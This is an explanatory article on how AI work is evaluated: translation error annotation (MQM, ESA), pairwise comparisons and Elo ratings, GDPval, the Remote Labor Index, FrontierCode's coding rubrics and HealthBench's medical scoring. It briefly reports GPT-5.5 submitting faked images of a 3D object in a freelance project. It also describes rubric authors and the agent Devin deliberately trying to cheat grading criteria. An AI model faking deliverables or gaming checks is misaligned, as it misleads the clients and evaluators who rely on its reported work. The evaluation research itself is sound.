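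The annotator reads a passage in the context of its document and highlights each error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). Each error gets a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style, and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor one is an imperfection, and a neutral mark records a personal preference. Each combination carries a weight:

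| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to annotate | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of the weights, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. If several people annotate the segment, the evaluator averages their sums.

In the sentence about the order, the annotators marked "Please ask" as a major mistranslation and "situation" as a minor fault of style, so the score is 5 + 1 = 6. If a second annotator had considered "Please ask" only awkward, because any reader can guess what it means, that person's score would have been 1 + 1 = 2 and the average 4, so the result depends mostly on one decision about severity.

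Evaluators also have to choose the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. They chose it for a statistical reason, which doesn't mean that a mistranslation does five times as much harm as a clumsy phrase. A user would want a far higher ratio for the leaflet in a box of medicine. Evaluators can recompute scores from error annotations with other weights without asking anyone to reread the texts, which is impossible if reviewers gave only a verdict or a single number.

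Developers can also use the list of errors to decide what to improve in each system. In English–German translation, the Tohoku system was average in fluency but outstanding in accuracy, while eTranslation was excellent in fluency and weaker in accuracy.

### Crowd workers and professionals

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to check the official results of WMT's 2020 evaluation. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators annotated the output of ten systems, some of which were human translators. Each segment went to three of the six. The researchers also collected ratings on a simple scale from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals.

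The rankings differed sharply for Chinese–English, where crowd workers had produced the official ratings. The table shows the rank of six of the ten systems under each method.

| System | Official crowd rating (of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translator B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
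| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The official evaluation ranked a professional human translator last, behind eight machines. Under MQM, the two human translators ranked first and second, with 3.43 and 3.62 error points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine. Across all the systems, the official and MQM rankings were negatively correlated.

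The last two columns of the table show that two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, ranked the systems in almost the same order. This answers much of the objection that the comparison proves the crowd wrong only if MQM is right. Who did the rating mattered more than which method they used. A simple scale was enough for experts to rank systems, but judging a particular sentence was harder, and the two groups agreed much less about individual segments.

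Crowd workers also rated the systems more alike. In English–German, their averages for the ten systems ran from 4.85 to 5.31 on the 0–6 scale, while the professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. One of the human translations was a deliberately free paraphrase. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine, but it came last in the official ranking, which relied on a mix of researchers and translators. Inexperienced reviewers of other kinds of work may well prefer familiar solutions too.

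Professionals also differ in severity. In Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient annotator gave an average of 3.50 error points and the harshest gave 6.27, while the best and worst machine systems were only 0.82 points apart. If each annotator had scored different systems, these differences in severity could have decided the ranking. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by giving each annotator all ten versions of the same documents, in random order and without names.

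They also calculated that, with one annotator per segment, a reliable ranking needs about 950 rated segments per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English. For a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave more accurate results than rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

### What translation evaluations use now

The official rating method that Freitag and colleagues criticised is now obsolete, as are the machine translation systems of 2020. MQM remains a reference standard, but it is slow, and for many languages few experts can apply it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). The annotator highlights errors and marks them as major or minor, without categorising them, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Because the highlighted errors are on the screen, the annotator has them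 in mind when choosing the score.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings made with Error Span Annotation (ESA) for most language pairs and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The organisers had every ESA segment annotated twice, which let them estimate disagreement. Every annotator also completed the same set of passages, so the organisers could see who was harsh and who was lenient. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

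For 2026, WMT (2026) moved to contrastive ESA, the method of Zouhar and colleagues. The annotator sees several translations of a document side by side but scores each one separately, so the ratings remain absolute. In the trial of the method, showing three translations at once cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, because the annotator read the original only once. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score slightly, by about half a point.

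*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ratings from the 2026 evaluation, in which 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first, but only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis included any human work.

The analysis also showed that rankings can depend on an easily overlooked choice, which is what the evaluator counts as one piece of work when averaging scores. In the 2026 data, a spoken document is a single item, while a software document can contain up to 37. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own translations, which were weakest on speech. These scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 systems when averaged over items, but the same ratings gave 67.4 and 20th place when averaged over documents. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth place to second with the same change.

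## Comparing AI work with a professional's side by side

Even with good instructions, two professionals who score the same translation can differ by 13 points out of 100. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or calls a tie, so judges don't have to agree on what a score of 60 means.

Side-by-side comparison helps when a quality is hard to specify. In one task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the audio technician of a touring band needs a one-page stage plot, a diagram of where the five musicians' microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers go. A reviewer can check some requirements one by one, such as whether the drummer's loudspeaker is at about ten o'clock. It is harder to write down how clear the page must be for a crew setting up in a hurry, but a technician comparing two plots can usually say which one to send.

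Comparison also remains informative when almost all models pass or almost all fail a set standard, because one output can still be better than another. Its weakness is that the better of two outputs can still be bad. Comparing against a professional's work partly solves this, since clients already pay for work of that standard.

### Running a comparison and counting ties

The AI and the professional need the same brief and files, or the result partly reflects who had better information. The evaluator then hides who made each output and shuffles the order, because a judge may favour the human, a particular company's model or whatever comes first. Judges should also be free to call a tie, since forcing them to choose between outputs they consider equal adds random noise. They should write down their reasons too, because a user will care more if an output lost over a wrong total than over an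 ugly font.

The usual summary is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) ÷ comparisons

This number depends heavily on the ties. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the model wins 40, the professional wins 45, and 15 are ties.

| Treatment of ties | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | 40% | 45% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Count a tie as a full win | 55% | 60% |

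In the last row, it is true that the model matches or beats professionals more than half the time, even though the professionals won more often. If the two sides were equally good and 15% of comparisons were ties, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 57.5%. A win-or-tie rate of 50% is therefore below parity whenever there are ties.

### Turning many comparisons into one scale

With 20 models, a separate win rate for every pair would fill a table of 190 entries. The Elo system, familiar from chess, replaces them with one rating per competitor. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is:

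P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100 ÷ 400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the chance of winning is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

To find the ratings, the evaluator fits a Bradley–Terry model, using a program to search for the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Two models that were never compared directly can then be compared through shared opponents. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then under the formula A has a 76% chance of beating C. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the evaluator sets one competitor's rating to a chosen number and calculates the rest relative to it. A rating of 1,800 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1,800 on another.

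The formula assumes that quality is a single quantity, which is only roughly true. In the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues set the human professionals' rating at 1,000 and rated the best AI agent, Manus, at 509. With that gap, the formula predicts that Manus would match the professionals on about 5.6% of projects, but evaluators found that it did so on 2.5%. Ratings are more reliable for comparing competitors of similar quality than for predicting results when one is much weaker.

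### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval to cover a broad range of office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and selected 44 mostly digital occupations, those with the highest total pay in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and reviewers checked each task about five times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from these.

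Other experts in the same occupation graded the work. They read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Because nine comparisons share each task, they carry less information than 1,980 independent ones would. OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the graders, but still recommends using human experts to grade.

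The experts could sometimes guess the source of a piece of work, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this result as "just over half" of the tasks, then corrected it to "just under half" in a later version of the paper.

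Across the four models analysed, experts most often preferred the human's work because the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often left out promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. Claude's strength was appearance, such as the layout of slides. The finer distinctions are less certain, because they changed between versions of the paper. The first version listed accuracy as GPT-5's strength and instruction-following as Claude's main weakness, while the later version lists instruction-following as a strength of both. A program sorted the experts' written reasons into categories, so an evaluator who uses such a breakdown should read a sample of the reasons themselves.

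Many of the losses were mild. When the experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losing outputs, they judged roughly half to be acceptable and another 23% to be better than the human's work.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly lower than the standard version, so differences of two or three points at this level probably mean little.

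A high win-or-tie rate also doesn't guarantee that an employer would be satisfied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

### GDPval-AA

Newer models are easier to find on GDPval-AA, a variant run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses the 220 public tasks, but the human deliverables are not used in scoring. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model judge drawn from a panel of three compares two models' submissions, labeled A and B. Early comparisons are spread evenly over opponents and tasks. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a contest with an obvious winner adds little information. A tie counts as half a win for each model, and the scale is fixed by setting DeepSeek V4.1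 Flash's rating at 1,600.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830. By the Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 55% of their comparisons. Both ratings have a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order could easily be reversed. Opus 5.5's lead over the reference model is much more certain, at 266 points, which gives it an 82% chance of winning a comparison.

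Neither number measures how the work compares with a professional's. If every model produced stage plots that no band could use, the best model would still have a high rating. GDPval-AA is useful for choosing between models, but deciding whether to give a model a job requires comparing its work with a professional's or with an explicit standard of acceptance.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues took most of their 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who sold them a past brief, its input files and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

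Evaluators look at the brief, the professional's deliverable and the AI's, then choose one of three ratings for the AI's work:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard and is also better overall.

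Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3, so it is a win-or-tie rate that includes an acceptance test.

Nearly all the first agents failed almost every project, so Mazeika and colleagues also compared the agents with each other. Evaluators said which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable and which was better overall. The answer about overall quality counted only if both deliverables were acceptable, so an unacceptable one couldn't beat an acceptable one by looking better. Manus completed about six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro about two, too few to tell confidently which agent was better. In the comparisons, Manus scored 98 points higher, which means it had about a 64% chance of beating Gemini 2.5 Pro on a given project.

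The evaluators agreed on the automation rating 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every answer was "no". Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The comparisons between agents give better evidence. In those, evaluators chose the same one of three answers 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

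Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each automation rating and were asked to take no more than 20. That is enough time to reject an eight-second video when the client ordered eight minutes, but it may be too little to find a hidden fault in a good architectural model. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the AI's work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time. For their cost calculations, they also rechecked every deliverable evaluators had marked as successful.

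### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, Manus had the best automation rate, at 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, updated the results in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November that model had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

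Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The limit per project was $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. The median freelancer charged $200, not much more than Fable 5's limit. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects. If it had failed all the remaining ones, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

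### Why the two benchmarks disagreed in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, readers could find claims that AI was close to matching professionals and claims that it failed at 97.5% of remote work. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, since the same model, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

The standard of judgment probably doesn't explain it either. In GDPval, an acceptable output still loses if the professional's is better. On the Remote Labor Index, the lowest rating is for work that a client would refuse, so its standard should be at least as forgiving. Evaluators there know which deliverable is the professional's, which could make them harsher towards the AI's. But 17.6% of the AI deliverables had problems such as corrupt files, which are unusable whoever made them, and 35.7% were incomplete.

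The most likely explanation is the difference in the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. Mazeika and colleagues say its tasks, such as writing and web research, are common to many professions, and argue that GDPval shows how much AI can help people rather than whether it can complete whole projects. Their own projects often require an agent to produce and inspect drawings, video or three-dimensional models. Agents in 2025 struggled to check such work, and a house might look different from one view to the next. They did much better on the projects most like GDPval's, such as reports and simple data visualisations.

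Task length may matter less than it seems. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, according to 新智元's report on the July results, the usual link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI did not hold.

The benchmarks still rank models differently. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, although its GDPval-AA rating was slightly lower. A model that ranks higher in one kind of work may not rank higher in another, so an evaluator should choose tasks and opponents to match the work the user needs done.

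### Polish and length

Judges may reward work that merely looks professional. The Decoder (2025) points out that over 80% of GDPval's deliverables are formatted files, where neat structure and strong visuals can raise ratings without better content. The models did much worse against the human experts on plain-text tasks, where that advantage disappears. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that these tasks also come from different occupations and involve different work, so formatting may not fully explain the gap.

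An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues shows how much presentation can matter. GPT-5 had been leaving black squares in over half of its PDF files. The researchers wrote a prompt that made it convert its files to images and inspect them, and had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. A manager would be right to prefer a report without black squares, but some of the gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also asked for checks of correctness.

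Polish can hide defects. 新智元 reports that GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a three-dimensional object in one Remote Labor Index project. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting its geometry, so they need the software and the time to use the work as a client would.

Another safeguard is to ask about substance and appearance separately. AA-Briefcase, a newer Artificial Analysis benchmark of long business projects, uses one comparison for the quality of the analysis, another for presentation, and a rubric of pass-or-fail checks. The rubric and the overall rating can rank models differently. In Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 passed 66.1% of the rubric checks and Opus 5.5 passed 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 had the slightly higher overall rating, 1,800 to 1,785.

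Length can also mislead judges, because a longer report looks more thorough. An evaluator can count how often the longer output wins and check whether the judges cited anything useful from the extra pages in their written reasons. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length in its version of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

### Rare severe errors

A win-or-tie rate counts every loss equally, so two models can both score 85% even if one loses only on style and the other occasionally recommends fraud. Experts called 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, which would be nearly 2% of all its outputs if the sample was typical. That figure leaves out any dangerous mistakes in winning outputs, because the experts rated only outputs that had lost. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can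 be disproportionately high in some fields.

Judges penalize serious errors that they notice. According to Artificial Analysis, experts in studies by the legal AI company Harvey named invented facts as a main reason for choosing between two otherwise thorough answers. But a benchmark of 220 tasks can easily miss a rare error. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 200 outputs, a single run has a one-in-three chance of containing none (0.995²²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Evaluators who worry about such mistakes have to search for them directly, including in outputs that won the comparison.

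### A weak or unusual opponent

A win is also weak evidence of quality if the professional's work was poor. GDPval's experts had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and its tasks went through repeated review, so careless human work is probably uncommon. Still, Patwardhan and colleagues note that their savings estimates ignore the possibility that the human deliverable is also unsatisfactory. They also suggest replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time, which would keep the benchmark difficult but remove the direct comparison with people.

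The Remote Labor Index may have the opposite bias. Its freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and supplied samples of their past work, probably leaving out their worst. The acceptance question helps because evaluators also have to consider what a reasonable client would accept.

Scoring human work in the same way would make both kinds of score easier to interpret, as in METR's study of merged patches. If judges rated a second professional's work as good as or better than the first's in 60% of comparisons, a model with a 60% win-or-tie rate would be doing as well as another professional.

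### Briefs without a conversation

In both benchmarks, the agent receives a brief and must complete the work without asking the client questions. GDPval's briefs supply the full context, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that finding out what is needed is often part of the job. To test the effect of missing context, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find certain data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They ran this test on an earlier set of tasks, so the win rates can't be compared with the main results.

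The model still couldn't ask questions when given the shorter prompts, so the experiment can't show whether it fell short because it guessed poorly or because it had no access to the client. A technician who didn't know where the drummer's loudspeaker should go would ask the drummer. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with a client or teamwork, and say that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at such work.

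## Scoring work against a written rubric

Pairwise comparison takes up a judge's time for every new pair of outputs. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and experts do most of the thinking once, before any model attempts the task. A person or a program then checks each output against the list, and developers can see which requirements the output missed. The disadvantage is that rubric scores leave out anything the experts didn't write down, even if a judge comparing two outputs would have reacted to it.

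### From an expert's judgment to a score

Criteria work best when two graders would apply them the same way. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of wording that is too vague, because the grader still has to decide what is appropriate. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, quote a stricter criterion from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. It requires the first one or two sentences of the answer to tell the user to call for help. Graders will rarely disagree about whether an answer meets this criterion, but an answer that gives the same advice in its third sentence fails.

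The author then gives each criterion a weight and decides which ones are blockers. A rubric needs both weights and blockers, as an invented example shows. Users of a website can't reset their password if they type their email address with a capital letter, and the maintainer asks an agent to fix this.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset works for addresses with capitals | Yes | 30 | Met | Met |
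| Existing features still work | Yes | 15 | Met | Met |
| Page doesn't reveal who has an account | Yes | 20 | Missed | Met |
| New test fails on the old code | No | 15 | Met | Missed |
| Patch reuses the project's own function for tidying addresses | No | 15 | Met | Met |
| Names and comments are clear | No | 5 | Met | Missed |

Patch A has a good test and is easy to read, but its new error message reveals when an address has no account, so a stranger could find out who uses the site. Patch B lacks a useful test and is harder to read. A plain weighted average would give each patch 80 out of 100, even though the project could merge only B. Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode gives zero to any patch that fails a blocker, meaning a requirement for merging, so under its rule A scores 0 and B scores 80.

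Giving the security criterion more weight wouldn't solve this. Even if it were worth 60 points instead of 20, patch A would earn 80 of 140 points, or 57%.

The blocker rule makes average scores harder to interpret. Every passing patch has met all three blockers, which are worth 65 points here, so no patch can score between 0 and 65. A model that averages 40 might pass half the time with patches averaging 80, or 60% of the time with patches averaging about 67. Lu and colleagues therefore report the pass rate as well as the score.

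The rule's fairness also depends on which criteria are made blockers. Harvey's legal benchmark in effect makes every criterion a blocker. FrontierCode's maintainers reserve blockers for defects that would stop them from merging the code, and usually count style and readability only towards the score.

### How FrontierCode checks six qualities

The first version of FrontierCode, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each, which comes to at least 6,000 hours. Their rubrics cover six qualities:

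| Quality | Main method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests, which a model may adapt for complex tasks | All the tests pass |
| No regressions | A command run on the project | The command reports no error |
| Clean build and style | A command run on the project | The command reports no error |
| Useful new tests | The agent's own tests, run on the unfixed code | The tests fail |
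| Restraint in scope | Limits on which files and how many lines change | The change stays within the limits |
| Code quality | A model judge that reads the patch with written instructions | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code exposes tests that check nothing. If a test for the password bug also passes on the old code, it doesn't detect the bug. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it is easy to satisfy when the task adds a new function. Any test that calls the function fails on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test never checks the function's output.

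A rubric can limit the scope of an agent's changes in three ways. It can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. It can cap the number of changed lines or files, or have a model check that the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function. The weakness of such limits is that a sound solution may need to change more than the rubric's author expected.

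Adapted tests address false negatives like those in SWE-bench. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model edit the tests or the application code so that the function names and error wording in the tests match the agent's solution, and then the tests run as usual. The adapted tests may let a real defect through, as some of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu loosened probably did, so an evaluator should check that known bad solutions still fail.

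Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Those figures imply a score of roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so the headline result depends heavily on which subset a company quotes. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reported the score from its best level, which slightly favours models with more levels.

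### Trying to cheat the rubric

A rubric's author knows what each criterion is supposed to mean, so they can easily miss other ways to satisfy it. FrontierCode therefore required a "hack report" for each task. To write it, the rubric's author first played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a passing score with a solution they knew was wrong or incomplete. In the password example, this programmer might write code that converts only the address used in the test to lower case. If that code passes, the test needs more addresses.

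The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. If this valid solution failed, the rubric was too rigid. Cognition also had Devin, its coding agent, look for ways to cheat.

Both exercises test whether the rubric separates good work from bad, but a score should also separate adequate work from excellent work. To calibrate the rubric for this, the author wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. If the author considers one solution clearly better than another but both score 75, a criterion is missing or the weights are wrong. A reviewer using ordinary tests can check each solution alone, because it is either right or wrong, but weighted criteria require comparing several solutions to see whether the scores put them in the right order.

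An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then reviewed every task. Researchers also solved a random sample of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions were clear and the grading fair.

Lu and colleagues describe their main result, an 81% figure, in two ways. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. These claims differ because misclassifications also include false negatives. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly passes 10 patches in every 100 and wrongly fails 20. Cutting only the false positives by 81% would leave about 22 errors in total, while cutting all errors by 81% would leave about six. SWE-Bench Pro was also easy to beat, given the defects OpenAI later found in it.

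A more convincing test would be to ask maintainers who did not help write the rubrics whether they would merge the passing patches, as METR did with SWE-bench patches. Lu and colleagues report no such test.

### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

An intermediate version, 1.1, tightened the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may look things up, but a run scores zero if the agent consults a source containing the solution.

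Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, made larger changes. Its tasks come from 55% more projects, include security fixes and performance work, and have 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting requirements that an agent can be expected to infer from the request and the existing code. The main example is a bug that occurs in two places when the request mentions only one. If the login page in the password example compares email addresses in the same faulty way, a thorough agent fixes that page too.

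A thoroughness criterion is fair only if a competent contributor could have worked out the requirement. Nobody could have guessed the function name `get_annotation` that one SWE-bench task required, but a programmer who finds a faulty comparison can search for others like it. Cases like the multi-line `LOG_WARNING()` message fall between these extremes and depend on the maintainer's opinion.

All the models Cognition compared scored lower on the new version. These are six of the eight:

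| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The drop reflects harder tasks and stricter grading, so it isn't evidence that the models got worse. The extra blockers alone could explain much of it. If blockers were equally hard and independent, and if scores were close to pass rates, 43% more blockers would lower Opus 5.5 from 54.6% to about 42%. Its actual score was slightly higher. The same calculation lowers Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 31%, but its actual score was lower, so something else must have hurt the weaker models, perhaps the larger tasks or the less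 obvious requirements. Cognition changed these features together, so their effects can't be separated.

The stricter version distinguishes models better, with the gap between the best and worst of the eight growing from about 11 percentage points to 28. But its standard may now be higher than what projects accept in practice. In 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged. Some of these edits fix edge cases that the original authors had overlooked. If the original change would now fail a blocker, the benchmark measures whether an unusually careful and strict reviewer would merge a patch.

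### A vendor that grades its own model

Cognition sells Devin and trains its own models, so it profits if they rank well. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% score on version 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's and came at a much lower cost. A month later, the same model scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and dropped from third to sixth of the eight models.

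The scores of Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, suggest that this drop did not come from tuning SWE-2 to the old version. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, so the benefit of that training carried over to the new tasks. Cognition also published the new version even though its own model does badly on it, which counts in its favour. Still, a company that decides what counts as good code can train its models towards the same standard without showing them any of the tasks.

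Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't see them in training, and lets other developers submit models for evaluation. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Researchers discovered the defects in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro because anyone could read the tasks. If one of FrontierCode's blockers is unreasonable, probably only Cognition and the person who wrote it could notice.

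### HealthBench and negative points

HealthBench applies rubrics to medical advice. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, which have 48,562 different criteria in total. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or clinician, and the model being tested writes the reply. A model judge decides which criteria apply to the reply.

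Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria describe faults, and the reply loses points if it has them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula:

score = (positive points earned + negative points incurred) ÷ (all positive points available)

In one conversation described by Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The example lists four criteria:

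| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply scores −3 out of 25 points, or −0.12. If it had begun by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68. The omission lowers the score by 20 points because it appears in the rubric twice, as a missed requirement and as a fault.

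That penalty is heavy, but it doesn't fail the reply on its own. If the rubric had another 50 points of positive criteria, a reply that met all of them, mentioned fluids, gave the dose and left out the call for help would still score 55 ÷ 75 = 0.73. Some other medical benchmarks are stricter. *InclusionMed* (2026) contrasts HealthBench's partial credit with PhysicianBench, where one failed checkpoint fails the whole case.

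A benchmark's overall score also depends on how it handles negative scores. In the standard procedure, a conversation can score below zero, and only the final average has a minimum of zero. Ravichandran and colleagues describe raising each negative score to zero before averaging, which hides the difference between a useless reply and a harmful one. They work for Synduct, which makes a medical assistant. If they scored the assistant this way, their comparison with OpenAI's published results makes it look better than it should.

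### The worst of several attempts

An average can also hide occasional dangerous replies to the same question. Suppose a model gives the 0.68 reply 95% of the time and the −0.12 reply 5% of the time. Its average is 0.64, close to the 0.68 it would score if it never left out the call for help.

For HealthBench, OpenAI therefore also used a measure called worst-at-k. The model answers each question k times, and the evaluator keeps the lowest score for each question and averages these scores over all the questions. With 16 attempts, the model in this example has a 56% chance of giving the bad reply at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so its worst-at-16 score would average about 0.23.

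The measure suits medicine because a patient gets one reply and can't average it with others. But it is harsher than any one patient's experience, and a single grading error by the model judge can lower it. It also falls as k, the number of attempts, rises, so two results are comparable only if they use the same k.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), for questions that clinicians bring to a chatbot at work. OpenAI chose the examples from 15,079 candidates, favouring those that were difficult for its recent models. In about a third of the final examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds.

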